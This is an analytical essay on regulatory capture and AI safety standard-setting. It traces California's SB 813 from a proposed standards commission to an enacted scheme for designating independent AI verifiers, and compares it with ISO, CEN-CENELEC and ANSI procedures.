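# How a Government Commission Can Use Outside AI Safety Standards Without Being Captured by the Firms It Regulates

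## Safety standards, how they gain legal force, and what capture means

A technical standard is a written, checkable specification of what a product, process or organisation must do. Standards cover the pitch of a screw thread, how fast a child's toy may burn and the records a factory keeps to show that it controls quality. Governments rely on them because a statute can rarely include that much detail. A legislature can require the risks of an AI system to be "acceptable", but someone then has to work out how an engineer would measure that. The companies that the law is supposed to restrain hold much of the knowledge needed to do this.

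The formal definition of a standard is narrower than the everyday one. Electropedia (2013), an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, gives the definition that international bodies use, a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The wording comes from a guide, ISO/IEC (2004), which its owners reconfirmed in February 2026. The United States government uses a broader definition. *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies on using outside standards, includes test methods, terminology and management practices, with or without consensus. It excludes professional rules of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published statement of its values does not count.

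A framework is looser, and organises how people should manage risks, often without any requirement that an outsider could test. For example, an auditor can check whether a firm logs every serious incident within a day, but can do very little to check whether it follows an instruction to foster a culture of risk awareness.

Both kinds of document exist for AI, and they come from quite different places:

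- ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and no safety threshold for any particular model.
- NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework the same year. Firms follow it voluntarily.
- CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the EU's AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission asked them for these in May 2023.
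- The developers write their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that should go with them, and each company can rewrite its document when it likes.

A standards body is an organisation, usually private, that writes standards through committees of interested parties. It bases its claim to be more than a trade association on its procedures. A consensus standard is adopted under rules on openness, balance and the handling of objections, and the Office of Management and Budget agreed with commenters that balance is meant to stop a single interest from dominating. A 2004 US statute gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust law, but only if their procedures include openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. When the testing firm NSS sued AMTSO, a group that sets standards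 for testing anti-malware software, the Justice Department intervened in June 2019 to argue that whether AMTSO qualified for this protection was an open question of fact (Competition Policy International, 2019).

### How an outside document acquires legal effect

A published standard binds nobody until a legislature, an agency or a court gives it legal force, which they can do in weaker or stronger ways.

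A standard has little legal force when the law only requires a regulator to consider it. US trade law requires federal agencies to take international standards into account and build on them where appropriate, but an agency can still reject them. Circular A-119 goes further by directing federal agencies to use consensus standards rather than write their own, unless doing so would conflict with the law or be impractical. The exception is broad because "impractical" includes cases where the outside standard would do the agency's job less well. The circular applies only to federal agencies, so it would not cover a state body such as California's proposed AI standards commission of 2026.

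A standard can also enter the law through a lawsuit. In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it may weigh a published standard as evidence of what careful firms do. A firm can still lose despite following the standard, or win despite ignoring it. The court can consider a standard that no regulator has adopted, so a commission with no power to make rules might still affect who pays for an accident.

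A presumption of conformity gives a standard still more legal force. Under a European system that dates from 1985, the European Commission can request a harmonised standard, one written to support a particular EU law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove by other means that its product meets the requirements, so most will follow it. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that most providers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own conformity. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the standards work, told the group he worries that a firm could complete every step a standard prescribes for detecting and correcting bias and still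 sell a system that discriminates.

An outside standard has the most legal force when the law makes it binding. Legislatures and agencies usually do this through incorporation by reference, in which a statute or rule cites the document and a firm that departs from it breaks the law. The standards body will keep revising its text, but the rule may still cite the old edition. The Office of Management and Budget wants agencies to review such rules periodically, though it lets them decline a new edition whose extra cost outweighs its benefit.

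The further up this ladder a document sits, the more a firm stands to gain from having shaped its wording.

### What capture means

The worry that regulated firms steer their regulators is much older than AI. George Stigler gave it its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. He argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry might want four things from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is usually worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. ProMarket (2021)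 traces Stigler's explanation of why voters tolerate this to Mancur Olson's work on collective action, which holds that producers are few and can organise, while consumers are many, poorly informed and unorganised.

The most detailed evidence in Stigler's paper concerns the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, which were in effect a technical standard. The obvious public reason for the limits was road damage. Stigler tested whether they also reflected the interests of farmers, who wanted heavy trucks, and of railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States allowed heavier trucks where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks competed less with railroads) and where the roads were better. Together, these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and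 about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, a difference that is hard to explain by the condition of the roads.

The pattern fits the theory well, but it is a pattern in outcomes. Stigler read the purpose of a rule off its effects, and that is the step that Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject. On their definition, capture happens when an industry, deliberately and by its own action, turns regulation from the public interest towards its own, and does so consistently or repeatedly. Anyone who alleges it should therefore show three things:

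1. an account of the public interest, specific enough that somebody could refute it;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Evidence that a firm had a motive to influence a rule, or benefited from it, does not satisfy this test. Safety rules often favour large firms even when nobody has manipulated them. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of American drug approval, whose costs big established companies bear far more easily than small innovators. A damning quotation is not enough either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the Commission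 satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer expected.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Even the strongest American candidate, the Civil Aeronautics Board, does not comfortably meet it. The board had not let a single new trunk airline start between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article, but Carpenter and Moss concede that proof of the airlines' own causal role "remains elusive". They accept that their test may miss real cases and think that false alarms are the more common error. That seems a fair trade for a historian judging an agency, but it is a worse one for somebody designing a commission,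 who has to guard against capture before there is any record to examine.

Two of Moss and Carpenter's refinements to the idea of capture bear on AI. First, they distinguish weak capture, in which the public still benefits from regulation but less than it should, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a fresh start. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. Second, they describe corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. In Stigler's account, by contrast, industries wanted more regulation to keep rivals out. The complaint about AI standards is mostly about corrosive capture, that large companies want the standards to be light and hard to enforce.

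Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition of capture in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They sort the AI industry's methods into 27 mechanisms and find 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The mechanisms range from lobbying and private meetings with regulators to the argument that regulation stifles innovation. They state that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, many of these instances would count as influence rather than capture, and they may or may not have changed a rule.

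Suppose a developer tells a commission that a proposed test gives meaningless results on its newest models. If the claim is true and the commission drops the test, the developer saves money and the public loses nothing, so this is honest reliance on industry knowledge. If the developer openly argues for a looser threshold, and the commission also hears its opponents and settles somewhere in between, that is ordinary influence. It becomes capture when the commission repeatedly gives way at the firms' urging and the public is harmed. The three can look the same from outside, and the commission itself may be unable to tell them apart if only the developer can run the test.

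### Information capture

Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how firms can come to dominate a regulator without bribing or charming its officials. It covers American rulemaking, chiefly at the Environmental Protection Agency. The law requires an agency to consider everything outsiders submit and does not limit how much they send, whereas appeal courts restrict the length of briefs and trial judges exclude evidence that wastes time. Participants have good reason to send more, since a point left out of the record is hard to raise in court later.

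As the file grows longer and more technical, reading it takes more work, and public interest groups drop out because they have little money and need issues they can explain to donors. The agency loses the people who would have told it which of the industry's points were trivial or wrong, and it faces a stream of detail from one side, backed by a credible threat to sue. Staff who joined out of conviction may end up relieved when industry drafts the text, because that gets a rule finished. Judges do not reliably correct this afterwards. *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, a later study by Wagner of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants, found that courts had reviewed only 8% of them.

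Wagner holds that information capture can happen even when the dominant firms are not trying to manipulate anything and officials are determined to resist. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, because their definition requires intent. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it has practical consequences. Rules against gifts and conflicts of interest do not help when only one side can afford to read the file. Wagner's remedies include appointing advocates for unrepresented interests and having courts defer more readily to an agency when a balanced range of groups took part.

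AI standards seem vulnerable to capture. In autumn 2024 the chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, published a dashboard of the committee's work that listed several dozen items. A software multinational can assign someone to every item, which a consumer group probably cannot do.

### The dilemma

A commission that excludes the firms loses knowledge it cannot easily get elsewhere about how models behave under test, what safeguards cost and which requirements nobody could meet. But firms that take part bring more staff, prepared draft text and a financial interest in the result. Europe let them take part. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for people who said they worked on JTC 21 and found 143, of whom 78 came from corporations or consultancies. The count is rough because CEN and CENELEC publish no membership list, but the European Commission acknowledged that industry supplies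 most of the participants and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". The campaigners see the same facts as evidence of capture. The headcount cannot settle the disagreement because it does not show whether industry members changed the text, or for whose benefit.

There are roughly four views on who should set AI safety standards. Some people want the public body to adopt standards that established standards bodies have already written. Others want a commission on which the law reserves seats for named interests such as industry, labour, academia and civil society. A third group thinks public officials should write the standards themselves, and a fourth wants the government to license private verifiers to assess AI systems and their developers. Much of the disagreement is about whether industry members really change what a standard says, whether a regulator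 can judge a framework it did not write, how much legal weight an adopted standard should carry, and who may see how it was made.

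## California's proposed AI standards commission and the law that replaced it

From 5 January to 24 August 2026, California's Senate Bill 813 proposed a commission that would evaluate AI safety standards written by others and publish its own for auditors to apply. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September (chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes) omits the commission and gives a smaller job to an existing state agency. Descriptions of the bill from January to late August are therefore out of date.

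The bill's author was state senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, and its sponsor was Fathom, a group that argues for independent verification of AI. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside organisation that promotes it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an entry in a legislative database run by a Californian news organisation, includes every version of the text. The versions cover much of the range of views on who should decide, giving the job first to private regulators, then to a commission closed to AI company employees, then to one with seats reserved for them, and finally to an agency that takes advice.

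### Private regulators under the Attorney General

The bill began in February 2025 as a proposal to make occupational therapists keep client records for ten years instead of seven. Californian legislators sometimes replace the entire text of a pending bill, and LegiScan's bill tracker, *CA SB813* (2026), dates the replacement here to 26 March. Under the new text, the Attorney General would designate private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations for three years at a time. Each would set safety requirements for AI models and applications, certify those that met them, and withdraw the certificate from any that fell short.

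An applicant had to submit a plan explaining how it would audit developers, how developers would disclose risks and incidents to it, how it would enforce whistleblower protections, and how it would handle a list of high-impact risks, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to models escaping their developer's control. The Attorney General had to judge whether the plan would keep risk acceptable and whether the applicant was independent of the AI industry, but could not modify the plan. Amendments on 1 May 2025 gave the state slightly more control. The Attorney General would now write minimum requirements for all plans and conflict-of-interest rules that made the organisations report on their boards, donors and certification income.

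In return, a developer with a certificate could have defended itself more easily against an injury lawsuit. According to the bill's opening findings, "semiprivate standards organizations" could serve a varied market better than government agencies.

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed this version 10–0 on 29 April. The Appropriations Committee then put it on the suspense file, where it holds bills that cost money until it decides on all of them in a single sitting. On 23 May the committee kept the bill there, which ended SB 813's progress for 2025.

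### A commission closed to AI company employees

McNerney revived the bill on 5 January 2026. The new version would create a public body, the California AI Standards and Safety Commission, to take over the Attorney General's job of designating private verifiers, which the bill now called independent verification organisations (IVOs). It also dropped the lawsuit provision.

The commission would have had eight members. The Governor would have appointed six, including one person who understood smaller AI businesses and another who understood frontier AI. The other four would have been an expert in ethics and representatives of civil society, workers and research institutions. The bill's wording for the first seat was someone who understood models or applications that "employ fewer than 100 employees", which presumably meant businesses of that size. The Attorney General and the state's Director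 of Emergency Services, or their deputies, would have held the other two seats.

The conflict-of-interest rules were strict:

- No member could work for a company that develops or deploys AI while serving.
- No member could own shares in a company that mainly develops AI, except through a mutual fund or exchange-traded fund.
- For a year after leaving, a member could not take a job with an IVO or apply to run one.
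- Nobody could serve more than two full four-year terms.

These rules address influence from salaries and shareholdings, but not what Wagner calls information capture. Members would have received $100 per day worked, which suggests part-time service, and would mainly have read long technical plans written by the applicants.

The actual standards were in the plans, where each applicant would propose its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, the metrics for measuring it, and the target levels. The commission could refuse a plan but not modify it, and the bill required it to designate at least one IVO. If every applicant had proposed a lenient definition, the commission would have had to either approve a lenient plan or break that requirement. Its best protection was its power to issue regulations on what any plan must contain, which it could have used before applications came in.

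Its other duties were mostly advisory. It would compare standards and testing methods from IVOs and other bodies, point out gaps, advise state agencies that buy or use AI, keep a public register of IVOs, and report to the Legislature every two years.

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved this version 5–2 on 22 January, and the full Senate passed it 31–7 five days later. *SB 813* (2026), the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' briefing for senators before the vote, listed both business and advocacy groups as opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Consumer Attorneys of California. The only supporters it listed were Fathom and 21 individuals. The briefing still gave cost estimates for the lawsuit provision that McNerney had deleted three weeks earlier, so some of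 the objections it recorded may have been to the older text.

### Seven seats

The bill then waited in the Assembly until May. McNerney rewrote it on 16 June in response to a problem that had defeated several other bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for the 1 July hearing, describes them. An early draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI developers, required a yearly independent audit, but the final law did not. A bill on companion chatbots also lost its audit requirement, and Newsom vetoed another. Business groups had argued that there were no agreed standards for auditing AI and no credentials for auditors. The committee's staff concluded that this gap, more than any dislike of audits, was the main obstacle.

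So McNerney began working with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee. Her bill, AB 1405, would create a register of AI auditors and set rules for their independence, and his bill would supply the standards those auditors applied. The commission now had seven members, and the July hearing changed how the state would choose three of them.

| Seat | Who filled it in the June text | After the July amendments |
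|---|---|---|
| Business that develops or deploys AI, more than 100 workers | Governor's choice | No change |
| Business that develops or deploys AI, fewer than 100 workers | Governor's choice | No change |
| Academic who has researched AI safety | Governor's choice | No change |
| Civil society | Governor's choice | Speaker of the Assembly's choice |
| Workers' legal and economic interests | Governor's choice | Senate Rules Committee's choice |
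| Accountancy | President of the California Board of Accountancy, or a deputy | An accountant with experience of AI assurance work, chosen by the Governor |
| Attorney General | The Attorney General, or a deputy | No change |

The top two rows show the biggest change from January. The earlier text barred anyone who worked for an AI company, while the new one reserved two of the seven seats for such companies. Reserving those seats meant ending the blanket ban on industry jobs, but McNerney also dropped the other safeguards for every seat. The June text had no rule on shareholdings, no waiting period after leaving and no limit on reappointment. The academic and the workers' representative could both have held stock in a leading AI developer. McNerney could easily have kept the January rules for the five non-industry seats.

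The industry seats may also not have brought in the knowledge that justifies having them. A business qualified if it developed *or deployed* AI and had more than 100 workers, which would cover a hospital chain or a supermarket that used AI. A company that only deploys AI mostly lacks a developer's inside knowledge of the models. The Governor could have chosen an engineer from a frontier developer, but the bill didn't require it.

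The July amendment on the accountancy seat replaced a public official from the Board of Accountancy, which regulates accountants, with a practising accountant who, in the words of the amendment, "represents the accounting and auditing profession". Accounting firms would be obvious candidates to sell the audits described in the commission's standards. Counting that seat, three of the seven members could have come from businesses with money at stake in the result. The accountant's interest would not always match the developers', since auditors might well prefer demanding standards, which mean more work for them.

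The Legislature's two appointments came from a request by Encode, an advocacy group that wanted lawmakers to choose a "meaningful share" of the members so that no branch of government dominated. The Governor would still have chosen four of the seven members, including both business members. The bill set no quorum or voting threshold, so decisions would presumably have required a simple majority, which the Governor's four appointees could have formed on their own.

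By the hearing, the consumer and civil liberties groups were no longer listed as opponents, and groups such as Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported the bill. Most of the remaining opposition came from business associations, including the Chamber of Commerce, which argued that seven people could not be expert in every field that uses AI. The committee passed the bill 11–2.

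### What the commission would have done

The commission's main job was to develop standards for AI auditors to use. It had to start by evaluating existing standards and frameworks from government agencies, standards bodies, auditors, independent experts, and private companies that develop or deploy AI. It would therefore have considered a framework such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's along with ISO and NIST documents. The bill did not rank these sources or provide a test for rejecting one.

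This arrangement would have been circular. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate national, international and industry-consensus standards into it. The commission would have drawn on these frameworks to write a standard, and the developers would then have explained how their frameworks took account of similar standards. That could have helped good practice spread between companies, but it could also have given official status to a weak practice shared by several of them, without anyone outside the industry having tested it.

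The commission would use this material to write two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would set out how an auditor checks whether an AI system meets the requirements of existing state law. An advanced safety standard would describe how to go substantially beyond those requirements. For SB 53, a minimum standard might list the records an auditor should inspect to check whether a developer follows the framework it published. An advanced standard might include tests of whether the safeguards in that framework work, a question SB 53 does not settle. Ordinary auditors could apply the minimum tier, while the IVOs, which the committee's analysis calls "super-auditors", would specialise in the advanced tier.

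The July amendments required "objective and clearly defined criteria" for developing standards. The criteria had to cover, among other things, foreseeable risks, the adequacy of measures against them, and whether the remaining risk was appropriate given a system's purpose and the people it affects. This was a lot to ask of a part-time body, and the commissioners would still have had to make the hardest judgement of how much remaining risk was appropriate.

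The bill gave outsiders two ways to contribute to the standards. Independent experts could submit advanced safety standards for the commission to evaluate, though they had no similar right for minimum standards. The commission had to convene working groups of stakeholders when it wrote or revised anything, but the bill didn't specify who should be in them. The commission could also run voluntary pilot programmes to see whether a standard worked.

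The commission would then publish each standard on its host agency's website, along with its tier, the law and type of AI system it applied to, and the dates of adoption and last revision. Standards bodies often charge for their texts. The June version required the commission to review every standard at least once a year. The July amendments required only regular reviews, because annual reviews would have taken more of the commission's time as the number of standards grew.

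The July text also required the commission to align its work, as far as practicable, with existing professional and regulatory standards for audit and assurance, and to accept reports that companies had already prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. This would have saved money for companies operating in many states, with little obvious loss of safety. But the alignment duty favored existing documents, which would have given whoever wrote them some influence over California's standards without sitting on any Californian body. Because the text named audit and assurance standards, the accounting profession stood to gain at least as much as AI developers. The words "to the extent practicable" left the commission free to depart from a bad document.

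None of this would have bound a company. The bill would have created no liability merely for failing to meet a standard, and the commission would have had to publish a notice that the state was not endorsing any AI system.

### The two bills it depended on

The commission's creation depended on two other bills. Until August, SB 813 would take effect only if the Legislature also enacted AB 1405, which would create the auditor register.

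The other condition concerned AB 1709, a bill by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal to create an e-Safety Advisory Commission. If that bill became law and the commission was formed, the section of SB 813 listing the seven seats would never take effect, and the e-Safety commission would take over the AI standards work. According to the committee's analysis, the condition was meant to avoid having two commissions with overlapping jobs, which is a sensible reason. But legislators and advocates spent early summer arguing about who would appoint the worker and civil society members, even though another clause in the same bill could have eliminated all the seats and given the work to a body whose membership SB 813 did not control.

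### How the commission disappeared

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11–3 on 13 August. Its list of that day's decisions, *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026), records one change to SB 813, the removal of "contingency language", which was the condition about AB 1405. The text still included the commission, its seven seats and the e-Safety fallback.

On 24 August McNerney submitted amendments that deleted the commission, both tiers of standards, the process for expert submissions and the pilot programmes. They also moved the work from the Business and Consumer Services Agency to the Government Operations Agency. On the same day the Assembly suspended one of its rules, withdrew the bill from the Rules Committee and sent it towards a floor vote. LegiScan records no committee vote on the bill after 13 August, so the only recorded votes on a version without the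 commission were in the two full houses on 30 August. The Assembly passed it 67–6. The Senate agreed by 37–0 according to LegiScan's history of the bill, or 39–0 according to its list of roll calls.

Neither the committee's list nor McNerney's announcement of the signing gives his reason for dropping the commission. He may have been responding to the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about expertise. In July the committee's staff had suggested addressing that complaint by either building the commission more fully into its host agency or letting working groups draft the standards and make recommendations to the commissioners. The final law resembles both ideas taken further, with an agency and working groups but no commissioners. This explanation is a guess, though, and it does not account for the change of agency. The work moved from the Business and Consumer Services Agency to the Government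 Operations Agency, which houses the state's Department of Technology. The first agency had the more obvious regulatory role. It had opened on 1 July with a remit for business regulation and consumer protection, under Rohit Chopra, a former director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The commission's removal does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Business associations had opposed the commission and its removal suited them, but no published evidence shows that they caused it. It is also debatable whether the public lost by the change, because nobody can say how good the commission's standards would have been.

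Two days after the big rewrite, McNerney amended the bill again. The 24 August text defined an IVO as an auditor with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The 26 August text dropped the word "financial" and allowed an IVO to take payment from the company at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the outcome. The change has a practical reason, since a strict reading of the earlier wording might have ruled out any auditor that lives on client fees. But an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee does not depend on the outcome.

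The second change narrowed the definition of a covered audit. On 24 August the term meant an assessment of whether an AI system met the minimum safety, reliability and security requirements of state law. By 26 August it meant an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company has put in place to comply. The new definition may be more realistic, because auditors are better at checking controls than at checking models. But a company can have all its controls in order and still release a dangerous model.

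### What the law requires

The enacted law requires the Government Operations Agency to decide who is qualified to assess AI. By 1 January 2028 the agency must work out how an auditor applies to become an IVO, what criteria it must meet, and when the agency should suspend an IVO or end its designation. The agency must consider grounds for removal that include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

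The agency must still "identify and consider" existing standards and frameworks, including those of AI developers. It considers them to write criteria for auditors, whereas under the July bill the commission would have evaluated them to write standards for AI systems. Each applicant describes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent to use them. This is closer to the January version than to the June one, but it drops the commission and the applicant's own definition of acceptable risk.

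The law kept in full the duties to align with existing audit standards and to avoid duplicate compliance work. It also explicitly does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the result as a voluntary framework and the first law of its kind in the country.

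Stakeholders now take part through working groups, which advise the agency on identifying standards and on its procedures and criteria. The law requires the groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Requiring competitors is presumably meant to stop one firm from steering a group towards its own methods. It works less well against interests that all the companies share, such as keeping tests cheap, which are the kind Stigler's theory is about.

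The law does not define an AI safety expert. A safety researcher employed by a large developer would seem to qualify, so a group made up entirely of company employees could satisfy the text. Workers, consumer groups and civil society lost their seats, and the agency now consults them "as appropriate", along with developers, auditors and standards bodies. The agency could still include them in a group, since the two named categories are a minimum, but it does not have to.

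The law also doesn't specify how many people sit in a group, who selects them, how long they serve or whether they must disclose their shareholdings. Its conflict-of-interest provisions apply to the IVOs but not to the people who advise the agency on choosing them. The strongest remaining protection is that officials make the decisions and the groups have no vote. The agency must also send the Legislature a report on what the groups found. Whether this protects the public depends on how well officials can judge the issues themselves when the engineers advising them agree with each other.

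The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no separate date for convening the working groups. Each IVO will send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its standards, methods and funding, but the first is not due until at least twelve months after the IVO is designated. If the agency uses all the time it has, the Legislature will not receive one before 2029.

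## The case for adopting what established standards bodies have written

The business groups that fought SB 813 argued that organisations such as ISO already write AI standards, and that a government should use those instead of setting up a competing standards body. On this view, a public body still chooses a suitable document, checks that it covers what the law requires, and gives it as much legal force as the legislature allows, but it leaves the technical text to the standards organisations' committees.

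### The argument against a Californian author

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that standards bodies have expertise a small commission would lack. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, it listed some of the fields that use AI, including health care, finance, transport and scientific research. Standards bodies, it wrote, bring together "thousands of technical experts, practitioners, researchers, and stakeholders" in specialised committees that work for years. SB 813 would have given a small commission the same range of subjects, and the Chamber wrote that "No seven individuals can reasonably be expected to possess the collective expertise" to judge technical standards in all of them.

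The comparison slightly overstates the standards bodies' advantage, because their thousands of experts are spread across many committees and far fewer people write any one document. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, lists 28 delegates in the national group that follows European and international work on AI standards. SB 813 also required working groups, so the seven members would not have worked alone.

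But the Chamber has a point about breadth. An AI system that reads medical scans fails in different ways from one that prices insurance. The ISO and IEC committee on AI, called SC 42, already takes part in joint working groups for health care and finance, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A new commission would have to build such groups from nothing.

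The Chamber also complained because the bill did not specify whether the commission would have to adopt standards under California's Administrative Procedure Act. The Act makes state agencies publish a proposed rule, take comments on it and defend it in court if somebody sues. In response, the committee's staff suggested that McNerney tie the adoption of standards to the Act. That would have been an easy fix, and the complaint alone is no reason to prefer private bodies, which the Act does not bind either.

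TechNet argued that state standards would multiply. Ohio was considering its own scheme for independent verification organisations and Connecticut was pursuing a pilot programme, so a developer selling in several states could face best practices that were "technically incompatible with one another". California was also negotiating audit rules in two other bills, and TechNet warned that the state could end up with two inconsistent systems.

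SB 813's standards would have been voluntary, so a conflict between states would have burdened companies less than TechNet implied. But under the July amendments, a court hearing a claim that an AI system had caused harm could have treated an audit under one of the commission's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A company might then have felt obliged to follow several states' voluntary standards to protect itself in each state.

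The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, wrote to McNerney on 25 August, the day after he deleted the commission from his bill. It welcomed the deletion but still opposed the bill, because it thought a state scheme for designating verifiers was "premature". It argued that the Legislature had not decided which uses of AI need an outside check or what the check should examine, and that the state might favour some assessment methods too early, while they were still developing. The alliance wanted AI standards, like those in other industries, to come from ISO and IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards.

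Its letter also contains a different complaint, that the scheme was too lax. An applicant would not have to show any minimum experience of assessing AI, hold accreditation from a recognised body, or prove that an independent party had validated its methods.

The second complaint is more persuasive. If AI auditing is too new for California to choose methods, it is hard to see why it isn't also too new for ISO and IEC, which in 2025 published requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. The alliance's best answer is that a state designation would "convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public", whereas anyone can ignore an ISO document. But California would give an ISO document the same credibility by adopting it. If the field is too new, that is a reason to wait no matter who writes the standards. In the meantime, the alliance wants the law to require companies to manage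 risks and assess the impact of high-risk systems themselves.

### How a committee makes a consensus standard

Much of the case for standards bodies depends on their procedure. The international definition of consensus is general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interested group, after an effort to reconcile conflicting arguments. This does not require unanimity, but it allows a determined group with standing to delay a text for a long time.

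EN 18286, a European standard on how providers of high-risk AI manage quality, is a convenient example because JTC 21 has taken it through the whole standards process.

1. **Proposal.** Somebody proposes a subject and a scope, and the committee's members decide whether to start. EN 18286 answers a request that the European Commission made in May 2023.
2. **Working group.** National standards bodies appoint experts to a group. JTC 21 has five groups, and the one on "operational aspects" took quality management.
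3. **Draft.** The group writes and rewrites until its members broadly agree. Members can ask it to reconsider a passage, and the same group spent part of autumn 2025 going through such requests on its risk management draft, clause by clause. It agreed the quality management draft unanimously on 14 October 2025.
4. **Public comment.** National bodies open the draft to comments from anyone interested, a stage that CEN and CENELEC call the public enquiry. For EN 18286 it ran until 22 January 2026.
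5. **Resolution of objections.** The working group goes through the comments and decides what to change.
6. **Vote.** The national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC then ratify it. They approved EN 18286 in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

The European Commission also assesses a harmonised standard before citing it in the Official Journal. Officials attend the committee's meetings as non-voting observers. ISO and IEC follow a similar sequence, with a committee draft and then a ballot of national bodies on a draft international standard. The ballot on their draft about AI system logs was due to last three months.

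This procedure seems harder to capture than the one in SB 813, though the bill's opponents did not make that argument. A firm that wanted to weaken EN 18286 had to get its wording past a working group of experts from several countries, public comment, the votes of national bodies and the Commission's review. Under the July version of SB 813, a firm would have needed only four votes out of seven.

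But each extra stage also takes time and staff, which is how Wagner's information capture works. ETUC (2026) told standards officials in January that only "professional" standardisers have the resources to take part. The confederation has no vote, so it can influence a result only by persuading the national bodies, and it does not have an expert for each of the 34 members of CEN and CENELEC. It can submit a formal opinion, but said this right has "limited teeth".

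### Rules against dominance

Standards bodies have rules for this problem. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write standards and publishes *Essential Requirements* for how they work. Under these rules, each organisation sorts the members of a voting committee into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. By ANSI's customary test, no category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards, or a majority on any other committee. A committee that fails the test must look for more members from the missing groups.

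ANSI also forbids dominance, which it defines as using superior leverage, strength or representation to shut out fair consideration of other views. But it requires a test for dominance only if an affected party complains in writing. Standards developers must respond in writing to objections, and objectors can appeal.

SB 813's commission would have come close to ANSI's limit of one third, with two business seats out of seven (29%). Counting the practising accountant as a third business seat would put it over the limit at 43%, although ANSI's rules would probably let a committee put auditors in a category of their own. The rule is limited because it covers only the number of seats, not who has the staff to write the drafts.

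In 2000, the World Trade Organization's members agreed on principles for international standards that call for transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Impartiality here means the process should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions. That helps a small developer against a large one, or an Indian company against an American one. It does little for the public when all suppliers want the same thing, such as a test they can all pass.

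Europe has no equivalent of ANSI's cap, because CEN and CENELEC organise votes by country. A 2012 EU regulation instead obliges them to encourage and facilitate the participation of small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers, and the EU funds some of that participation. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission put the average yearly grant at €1.37 million for ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 for ETUC, which represents workers. These grants cover their work on all standards, of which AI is a small part.

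### The American preference for consensus standards

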